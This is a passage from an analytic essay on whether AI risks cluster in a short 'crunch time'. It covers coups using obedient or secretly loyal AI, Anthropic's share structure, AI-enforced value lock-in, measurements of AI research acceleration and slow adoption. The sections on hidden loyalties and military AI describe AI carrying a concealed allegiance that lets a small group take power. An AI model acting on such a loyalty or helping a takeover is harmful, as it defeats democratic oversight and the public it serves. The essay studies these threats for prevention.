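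The crunch-time view best fits the case where one group has exclusive access to superior AI. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, and the danger would fall once others caught up.

An AI's hidden loyalty is harder to place in time. Someone might create it during crunch time, but the coup could come five years later. If auditors could still find and remove the loyalty in the meantime, the point of no return would come when the army relied on the AI so heavily that it could no longer turn the AI off. Counting this as a crunch-time risk would correctly identify when to prevent it, but would date the danger too early.

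One country or company could also come to own nearly everything if it grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough. Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while all other countries grow by 5%. Its share would be about 39% after three years and would reach 99% after about 27 years, or after about nine years if its economy doubled every year. A brief lead in AI would therefore not be enough unless the country extended it or used it to take power in some other way.

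### Who controls an AI company

Cotra's plan for crunch time depends on someone at the leading company deciding to move AI labour to protective work. Whoever has that authority could also direct the labour elsewhere, so it matters who they are and who can overrule them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, shows how formal control of an AI company can work. Under the plan, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders gets a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Public shareholders and others with ordinary voting shares divide the remaining 49.9%, so they can't outvote the special share on those matters. Nothing in the plan suggests that anyone at Anthropic intends to seize power.

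The special share gives the founders no right to profits. They also own ordinary shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days.

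However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, has the power to choose most of the board. The trust has seats for five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed it to keep them free of a financial interest in Anthropic, so that they could balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. On his reading, the trust would run the company once enough founders had left.

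This structure could make it easier for Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit, because investors who wanted faster returns couldn't vote the founders out. It also leaves a handful of people with final authority over a company that raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Whether that is reassuring depends largely on how much one trusts those people and their successors.

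Outsiders also can't learn much from voting rights about who controls the AI day to day. A board can dismiss a chief executive who misuses the company's best model, but only if it learns of the misuse. To judge the risk of a coup, an outsider would need to know who can change a model's training, who can run millions of copies, and whether anyone else would notice.

### What could prevent a small group from taking power

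Competition between AI developers offers some protection, because no company can easily overpower rivals with similar AI. Even the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leaders. But if AI progress became ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Competition between companies also does little to stop a president who controls an automated army, and competition between countries could encourage them to automate their armies too quickly.

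Constitutions are a stronger protection while people still carry out the government's orders. A court can rule that an order is illegal, and officials and soldiers can refuse to follow it. Powerful people also have much to lose from someone else's coup, so many of them would help resist one. The rarity of coups in mature democracies is good evidence that these checks work in countries with human armies, but much weaker evidence that they would work in a country where the machines obey one person.

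Governments could instead make sure that courts, legislatures and independent auditors have AI as good as the executive's. This would directly reduce the danger from exclusive access and help auditors look for hidden loyalties. Governments could limit access to trusted institutions to avoid giving dangerous capabilities to the public. But even with excellent AI advice, a court would have no armed force to enforce its rulings.

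Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that people now provide. AI might even refuse more reliably than people. Someone planning a coup can look for the few officers willing to join, but if every copy of a model refuses, there may be no willing copy. However, a single flaw could affect every copy.

Relying on refusal has three problems. An executive coup can proceed through individually legal changes, so AI that followed the law might help with each one. The people who control the AI's training might remove its refusals when they became inconvenient, and an AI designed to accept correction would let them. As Davidson's 10% example shows, AI that refuses to join a coup might also do nothing to stop it. Training AI to resist coups actively would be risky too, because it might misjudge who was acting lawfully and fight the legitimate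 government.

Some protections also shift the risk from one group to another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company less likely but one by the government more likely. Even audits for hidden loyalties could make a government coup more likely, because they could remove a loyalty that a well-meaning company might have used to disable its AI if a government tried to seize power with it.

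If several independent institutions had to approve any change to military AI, none of them could make one alone. They could still conspire, but whoever wanted the change would again have to persuade people who can refuse. Governments would have to introduce this rule before they automate their armies, while there are still soldiers who could enforce it.

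## How an early arrangement could become permanent

A group that used obedient AI to take power would still have to keep it, and no ruler has kept power forever. Rulers die, their supporters change sides, and new inventions or foreign armies bring down governments. AI might remove enough of these threats for an arrangement made soon after human-level AI is developed to last as long as civilisation does. The arrangement could be a dictatorship, a democracy or a rule about who owns the Moon.

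The standard account is *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run fate is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition allows for later change. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner might change its government many times, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won.

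In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse. The term includes cases where rulers could change an arrangement at any time but never want to.

### How AI could preserve a goal

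In MacAskill's summary of the argument, a country, company or alliance that dominates the world militarily wants to preserve a constitution. It would first train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal. Human judges interpret a text whose authors died long ago, and each generation reads it a little differently. But an AI's parameters are a computer file, so a regime could keep the original interpreter as well as the text.

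The regime would then store copies of the AI in several places. Suppose that each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and that an annual check replaces any copy that differs from the majority. The check would fail only if at least three copies were corrupted in the same year, and the probability of that is about one in 100,000. With 11 copies, the probability falls below one in two billion.

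Next, the AI would need the power to enforce the constitution. It might run the country itself, or the regime might build all its military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building AI that doesn't.

These systems would have to keep learning, which could change their goals. The regime could therefore reload the stored original from time to time and have it check the others. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who helped write the US Constitution, and asking them what it means. The regime would not have to persuade an heir, a party or a new generation of soldiers to continue its work.

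Computers already copy files almost perfectly, so that part of the argument is solid. It is much less clear that a regime could give the first AI the right goal, or trust it to check its successors. An old AI examining a far more capable one would face the same problem as companies that want to use weaker AI to align stronger AI.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar chain of guarantees. Each AI would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee, such as never helping one country violate another's sovereignty. The method would probably require developers to give up some of their ability to change an AI's goals, which they would normally use to correct mistakes. A regime that tried this too early might lock in a misaligned AI instead of its constitution.

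### What ended earlier regimes

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. Regimes most often ended through coups or through changes guided by the people in power, and least often through the natural death of a leader. AI would affect some of these causes much more than others.

| What has ended regimes | How AI could prevent it | What could still end the regime |
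|---|---|---|
| Coups | AI soldiers might have no loyalty that a rival commander could win over | People who control the AI's training could stage a coup |
| Change guided by the rulers | AI could refuse to carry out changes that the constitution forbids | Rulers who never bound themselves could change their minds |
| Popular uprisings | Surveillance could expose the organisers, and the state could do without striking workers | The public might have capable AI of its own |
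| Death and succession | Stored AI doesn't age, and medicine might greatly extend rulers' lives | A long-lived ruler could still adopt new values |
| War and foreign intervention | A world government would have no foreign enemies, and strong defences could protect a single state | A rival could invent better weapons |
| Economic crises and disasters | Better forecasts would give rulers more time to prepare | Some shocks would still surprise them |

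Dictatorships usually survive the death of the dictator. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime lasted through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left in some other way, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Surviving officials usually want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree on a successor.

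A regime can survive while its values change. The Communist Party still ruled the Soviet Union after Stalin died, but his successors ended the mass terror. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who had copied his mind onto a computer, or trained an AI to imitate his personality closely, and then filled the government, army and police with copies, so that no successor would have softened the regime.

A regime can also fall while something important about it lasts. Djuve and colleagues note that democracy followed only a minority of regime breakdowns since the Second World War, citing data from Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014). A country could therefore remain a dictatorship for centuries even if no dictator kept power for long.

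Making a single regime permanent would require removing nearly every cause of its fall. From 1880 to the First World War, a fairly stable period, between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year. At 3% a year, half would fall within 23 years. If AI prevented four fifths of those breakdowns, half would still fall within about 115 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need an annual risk of only about 0.07%. (These figures exaggerate how quickly power changes hands, because Djuve and colleagues count reforms such as giving women the vote as a change of regime.)

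### Treaties, AI values and space

Countries could make arrangements permanent without a world government. Two rivals could sign a treaty that all military and police AI in both countries must obey, provided that each could inspect the other's AI well enough to verify compliance. Both might want such a treaty to avoid a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that one country could bind itself alone, for instance by irrevocably committing to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Later generations could not withdraw that threat, even if retaliating would also hurt the country's own people.

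The values that developers give to AI could matter even more, because MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work similarly, in which case designing every new mind to share today's values could stop it. A dictator who designed the population to approve of the regime would not need a secret police. People might also learn to edit their own minds, which would let a religious zealot choose never to doubt their faith again.

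MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about ethics and to reason well about it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that an AI with slightly faulty methods of moral reasoning might correct them, whereas one with slightly faulty values would tend to protect them. He doubts that companies will build AI that approaches ethics this way, since they want models that behave predictably and avoid controversy. This aim also conflicts with corrigibility, because such an AI could be harder for people to correct.

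People will also have to decide what rights AI systems should have. If AI systems could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters. If they were property, their owners would get used to the benefits and resist any change. Either choice could become permanent before anyone knew whether AI systems had experiences that mattered morally.

A country could also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by expanding into space. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that captured even a small share of the rest could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Other star systems might be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill calculates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total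 energy output.

Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. The evidence that one group could get to space resources first is better. A working paper described by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) found that the space economy already has one dominant firm, SpaceX, and weak international rules. A Forethought podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

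### Outcomes that nobody chose

Competition can also lock in an outcome that none of the competitors wanted. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) argues that competitive pressure has shaped history more than deliberate choice. For example, Japan's elite readopted firearms and took up Western institutions to avoid being colonised, even though this went against their values. Advanced AI could let people resist such pressure and choose their future, or it could increase the pressure.

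The economist Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill mixes up these two processes. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson separates a power that takes over the world and imposes its values from competition that gradually makes some values more common than others. The distinction matters for prevention. Other people can stop a would-be dictator, or the dictator can reconsider. But changing one leader's mind accomplishes very little if a set of values spreads because everyone who rejects it loses money or territory.

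Ordinary use of AI might also keep people's values from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population whose members often use AI, and finds that value lock-in is a prominent risk when the AI doesn't adapt as people's values change.

A simpler model shows how this could happen. Suppose that public opinion on some moral question would shift by one point a year on its own, and that AI assistants trained on the original opinion pull it back each year by a tenth of the distance it has moved. Over 50 years, opinion would move 50 points without the assistants but only about ten with them, because at that distance the pull would cancel the shift. Developers could end this pull by updating the assistants, so the lock-in is weaker than that of an AI-enforced constitution. But they might not realize that the assistants were holding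 opinion back.

### Why lock-in might fail

Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it tends to stop working properly as the systems around it change. A regime could reload the original AI, which no firm can do with its founder. But keeping multiple copies protects only against independent errors, because any flaw in the original that an attacker can exploit is also in every copy.

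Circumstances will also change in ways the founders didn't foresee. MacAskill expects fewer upheavals once civilisation has discovered almost every technology it ever will. This seems plausible, but a regime would first have to survive the period when AI produces new technologies faster than ever.

Even a perfectly loyal AI would have to decide how old rules applied to new cases. MacAskill's example of Madison and Hamilton is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank. Madison thought it didn't, but as president in 1816 he signed the law that created a second one. AI could raise much stranger questions, such as how a constitution that gives every person one vote should apply to someone who makes a million copies of their own mind.

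An AI judge could at least answer such questions consistently. But its answers might depend on accidents of its training, and the resulting society might horrify the people who wrote the constitution. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could preserve exactly the values they wanted, but a much weaker reason to think that society would remain able to change, because a badly interpreted constitution can be just as permanent as a well-interpreted one.

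Rivals could also overthrow a regime that refused to change. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* predicts that groups that lock themselves in will lose to groups that can still adapt. That is probably true if they compete on roughly equal terms, but a world government would have no such competitors. Hanson points out that even a world government would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, but that is too far off to be reassuring.

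### When the outcome would become fixed

A regime could become permanent even if it lacks the technology for permanent rule when it takes power. MacAskill describes a world government that can count on ten years in power, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a regime lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and each period were twice as long as the last, it would eventually fall. But if the first period were ten years, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the chance of losing power also halved with each period, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

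The decisive event could come long before the harm. Suppose a government automates its army during an intelligence explosion and gives the president sole command. The first two presidents behave well, but the third uses the army to abolish elections, 15 years after it was automated. If the legislature lost any real power to change the arrangement at the start, the decisive mistake was made then. If it could still have taken back control, the country had 15 more years in which to prevent the coup, but it was also at risk throughout that time.

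If early decisions are hard to reverse, lock-in supports part of the crunch-time view, because work done during crunch time would have unusually large effects even though most of the harm would come later. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill thinks there is more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years. If one does, many of the technologies that make lock-in possible could arrive in quick succession.

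But MacAskill doesn't expect everything to be settled this century. He expects the variance in how valuable the future could be, a measure of how much remains undecided, to fall by about a third by 2100. Most of that fall would come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Others doubt that people can predictably affect the distant future. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports a strong intuition that the effects of most actions "wash out", often within years, but accepts that AI could make them last longer. In *Weak point in most important century*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but no one can test whether an institution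 could last a million years.

If institutions stay changeable, the danger lasts longer, because each new government, technology or economic crisis gives someone another chance to lock in a terrible arrangement. A free society has to prevent every such attempt, since a single success would be permanent.

### Keeping options open and securing protections

One response is to lock in something good as soon as possible. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that this risks locking in mistakes that nobody can yet see. But waiting also has risks.

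Suppose that someone has a 2% chance each year of seizing permanent power. Making a constitution permanent after five years would end that risk, but the rush would leave a 30% chance that the constitution contained a disastrous mistake. The chance of a good outcome would be about 63%. Waiting 20 years would cut the chance of a mistake to 10%, but the longer exposure to a seizure of power would leave the chance of a good outcome at about 60%. If temporary protections cut the annual risk to 0.5% after year five, and nothing was made permanent until year 20, the chance would rise to about 75%. Temporary protections can therefore be better than either rushing or simply waiting, provided that they do keep people from seizing power.

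MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took another four. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project.

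Calendar time might be a poor guide to how long a law should last during an intelligence explosion. If AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade, a law that lasted 20 years would cover two centuries of progress. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing.

Decisions about space may be easier to postpone, since few people have a stake in distant stars yet. Countries could agree now that nobody may claim resources outside the solar system without international consent. They could also agree to limits on resources within the solar system that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's economy.

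Preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas, which MacAskill called the "lock-in paradox" in his 2022 book. If people are free to change any rule, they are also free to give a dictator permanent power. Hanson objects that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between countries, or to hold back change while people reflect, could easily cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

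Constitutions show that partial lock-in can protect very different things. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, a limit that people who want to keep options open can readily accept. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That rule preserves a political bargain from 1787 and gives Wyoming as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people.

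Expiry dates could make this problem worse if they applied to every law, because a group that wanted to seize power could block the renewal of a law against doing so. It would be safer if bans on seizing power stayed in force until several independent institutions agreed to change them, while grants of power lapsed unless those institutions renewed them. A president's emergency control over military AI would then end automatically unless renewed, while the ban on using that AI against the legislature would stay in force.

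## How the speed of AI progress brings the risks together or spreads them out

Defenders of the crunch-time view can accept all four kinds of risk and still expect them to arrive together. If AI produces decades of change in a few years, misuse, loss of influence, successive generations of AI and struggles for power could all fall within one short period. Preparing for that period would then cover most of the danger.

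*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century of technological progress happens in a decade. On that scale, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had about 31 hours, including time for sleep, to resolve the Cuban missile crisis instead of 13 days.

### Counting in years and in AI generations

Suppose that each of the next ten AI generations has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through failed alignment, for a total risk of about 18%. If one generation arrives each year, the risk is 2% a year for a decade. If all ten arrive in a single year, that year carries the full 18%. The risk per generation is the same in both cases, so people can agree on it and still disagree about whether the risk is concentrated in time.

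The risk from misuse, by contrast, builds up with time. At 1% a year, it adds nearly 10% over the slow decade but only 1% over the fast year. The fast total is smaller only because it covers less time, and people would still live through the other nine years with much stronger AI in circulation.

Lawmaking, elections and building projects also take place in calendar time. If a legislature needed three years to pass a law, three new AI generations would appear in that time in the slow case, and 30 in the fast case if that pace continued.

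How much AI compresses a process depends on how much of the process AI can speed up. If AI makes a fraction a of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

times as fast. For example, if a new medicine takes five years of research and five years of trials, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from ten years to five and a half. Even instant research would leave five years.

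### Three ways AI could speed up its own progress

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra recommended *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson and his Forethought colleagues. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build and run the factories that make chips.

| What AI improves | How the loop works | What could slow it down |
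|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms and data make AI more capable on existing chips, and that AI finds further improvements | Experiments need computing power, large training runs take time, and new ideas get harder to find |
| Chip technology | AI designs chips that do more computation, which lets more or better AI work on the next design | Engineers have to make and test prototypes, and factories may need new equipment |
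| Chip production | AI and robots build more chip factories, which make the chips for more AI | Construction, mining, power supply and the robots themselves |

A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop. It could happen inside one company in months, which fits the crunch-time view best and gives that company the greatest opportunity to take power. Adding chip technology would also involve chip designers and equipment makers. An explosion that uses all three loops would involve much of the world's industry, so it would probably take longer, be easier for outsiders to see, and spread power among more groups.

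Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, examine what each loop needs in order to speed up. For software, let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, and works faster in proportion to its efficiency, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, a first doubling that took six months would be followed by one of about four months and then one of three. With r = 0.5, the second would take a year and the third two years. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

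80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that estimates from past research allow for a value below 1, but that there is a good chance it is higher. It also reports Davidson's estimate from March 2025 that automation would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly ten years. The ten yearly generations in the earlier example would take more than three years at three times the normal speed, and one year at ten times.

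### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best evidence on the software loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation in which researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes because of Anthropic's redactions.

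Doubling overall progress takes much more than twice as much research. Suppose software used to provide two thirds of the progress and extra training compute provided the rest. If compute's contribution stays the same, software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research labour has to speed up by 2.5 squared, or about six times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation, adds that the easier ideas have since run out, and estimates about ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

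Cotra treats this as a reason to expect very fast progress, since a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same figures, researchers who work ten times as fast make only twice as much progress, because computing power limits them. Most of society depends on many more slow inputs like this than an AI company does.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, but a shortage of compute could still start to matter later. He adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and that society couldn't handle that either.

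Anthropic's speed-up may also have a less dramatic explanation. In the post series *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason and when coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, so perhaps it got the same one-off benefit from reasoning training a year later. This fits the public data well, though METR saw evidence that isn't public.

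A similar dispute surrounds pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the decline should slow once that research has been used up, and a few more models would show whether it does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the measure also leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

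### From test results to real work

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, they would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, about 22 months later.

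Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But outside the range from two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Recent progress is well above that range, so the unevenness explains little of it.

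A more serious problem is that METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

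Experimental skill is closer to judgement, and AI now does well at part of it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. This means it could reach a result in about 17 hours that took the expert 40.

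That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they measured the quality of the final results instead of how quickly the models reached the experts' level. The doubling time was then 14.6 months. AI's speed at reaching a good answer may be improving much faster than its ability to find an excellent one. The tasks also gave quick feedback, and the researchers had already chosen the problems.

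Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. If this gap lasts, capabilities research could speed up well before the safety research that depends on good judgement.

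AI agents appear less capable in ordinary work than in the tests. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most, not 27 hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap when the standard is 80% success. An estimate based on METR's data gave the best model in September a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal figure too low.

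A constant gap between test tasks and real tasks would only delay progress on real work. If AI handled real tasks a tenth as long as test tasks, and both lengths doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be a year behind. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because internal horizons rose much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. Four months is a short period to judge from, but companies could settle whether the gap is growing fairly soon by publishing the same figures regularly.

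None of these studies measured how quickly hospitals, courts or armies change.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI forecasts, compare AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, with adoption taking most of that time.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, the building of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations, each with its own speed limit. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the building and the work around it. Mistakes slow adoption further in dangerous settings. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed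 well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

On this view, accidents, misuse and growing inequality would appear in many places at different times, and people would correct most of them as they went along, so no single window would decide everything. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning defences that work without anyone predicting exactly what will go wrong. For example, an email service can check incoming messages for signs of fraud, even though a model can't reliably detect whether an email it is writing will help a fraudster. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies because that could create single points of failure and concentrate power.

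Kapoor still expects open-ended work to be difficult for AI. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 he welcomed METR's more creative tests and said the models' poor results on them didn't surprise him.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change often point out that growth in the richest economies stayed around 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look further back, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and argue that it rose because more people produced more ideas, which then supported more people. AI and robots that could make more of themselves might restart that process. People who expect slow change think enthusiasts always forget the obstacles, while those who expect fast change think sceptics always assume some obstacle will be big enough to keep change slow.

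The history of adoption is good evidence about hospitals and large companies, but a poor guide to three other groups. AI companies can use their own models the day they finish training, so research could speed up before anyone else adopts them. Criminals don't need approval from regulators or ethics boards. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, though they would still need customers, permits and buildings.

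Slow adoption can make misuse more dangerous, because it delays defenders more than attackers. So if an institution changes slowly, that is a reason to start strengthening it early, whether or not AI research is about to accelerate dramatically.

### The risks that fast research would not compress

Repeated alignment failures would move closest together, because faster research brings new AI generations sooner. A power grab that depends on one company's lead would also fall in or near the window.

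Misuse would extend beyond the window at both ends, because it has already begun and weaker models would remain available after the best AI became safe. New weapons might appear in quick succession, but the danger from each would last until people had built defences against it.

Gradual disempowerment depends more on adoption than on research. Suppose AI that can do every office job appears tomorrow, and employers replace 10% of the remaining human workers each year. After ten years, people would still do about 35% of the work. With the same AI but a replacement rate of 30% a year, they would do about half the work after two years and 3% after ten. Competition could push employers towards the faster rate, while unions, laws and customers who prefer people could slow them down.

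Some routes to power concentration are slow for the same reason. For example, a leader can't order an automated army to seize power until the country has built one, which could take years of budgets and contracts.

How far apart these risks fall depends partly on when AI can speed up physical work. Cotra thinks that AI better than any human expert at computer-based work might have robots building its factories within a year or two. Chip production, weapons and the replacement of manual workers could then accelerate soon after software, and most of the danger would arrive within one period. If it took 15 years to get robots building the factories, the world could get through a software intelligence explosion and face a second dangerous period much later, under different governments and with many of the original safeguards out of date.

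## Preparations that suit each pattern of risk

If the dangers come years apart, people can't leave all their preparation to the AI available at crunch time. What to start now depends on how long the work takes, whether its results will still protect people after the first dangerous period, and whether later AI could do it instead. A vaccine factory is slow to build, lasts for decades and depends more on construction than on clever ideas, so it makes sense to start early. A search for flaws in today's software takes days, soon needs repeating and gets easier with each new model. Much of that work can wait, except finding the flaws that attackers could already use.

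The table applies these questions to the main proposals. The lead times are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time to build | Useful after the first danger? | Could later AI do it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Months to years | Yes, if replaced as it ages | Least of all | In use |
| Pathogen detection | Years for wide coverage | Yes | The analysis, but not the sampling | In use on a limited scale |
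| Screening of DNA orders | Months for software, years for laws | Only with updates | Much of it | In use, often voluntary |
| Software repair | Days to years | Partly, since new flaws appear | Most of it, except some installation | In use |
| Waits and limits on new AI | Weeks for one company, years for a treaty | Yes, if they apply to every generation | It could help to check compliance | One company has a short wait |
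| Wider capital ownership | Years to decades | Yes, while the state protects it | Very little | Tried on a small scale |
| Limits on AI in armies and government | Years | Yes, while someone can enforce them | Very little | Mostly proposals |
| Shared access to strong AI | Months | Only if renewed for each model | Some of it | Tried with a few organisations |
| Measuring human influence | Months to start, years to show a trend | Yes | The analysis, but not the early data | Early studies |

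### Defences against early misuse

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that work on physical stockpiles should start early because AI may help least there. Suppose a country wants reusable respirators for ten million essential workers, such as nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff. If its factories can make 500,000 a month, the job takes 20 months. If the country started at the beginning of Cotra's twelve-month crunch time, four million workers would still have no respirator at the end. AI that doubled the factories' output on the first day would cut the job to ten months, but an attack could come sooner.

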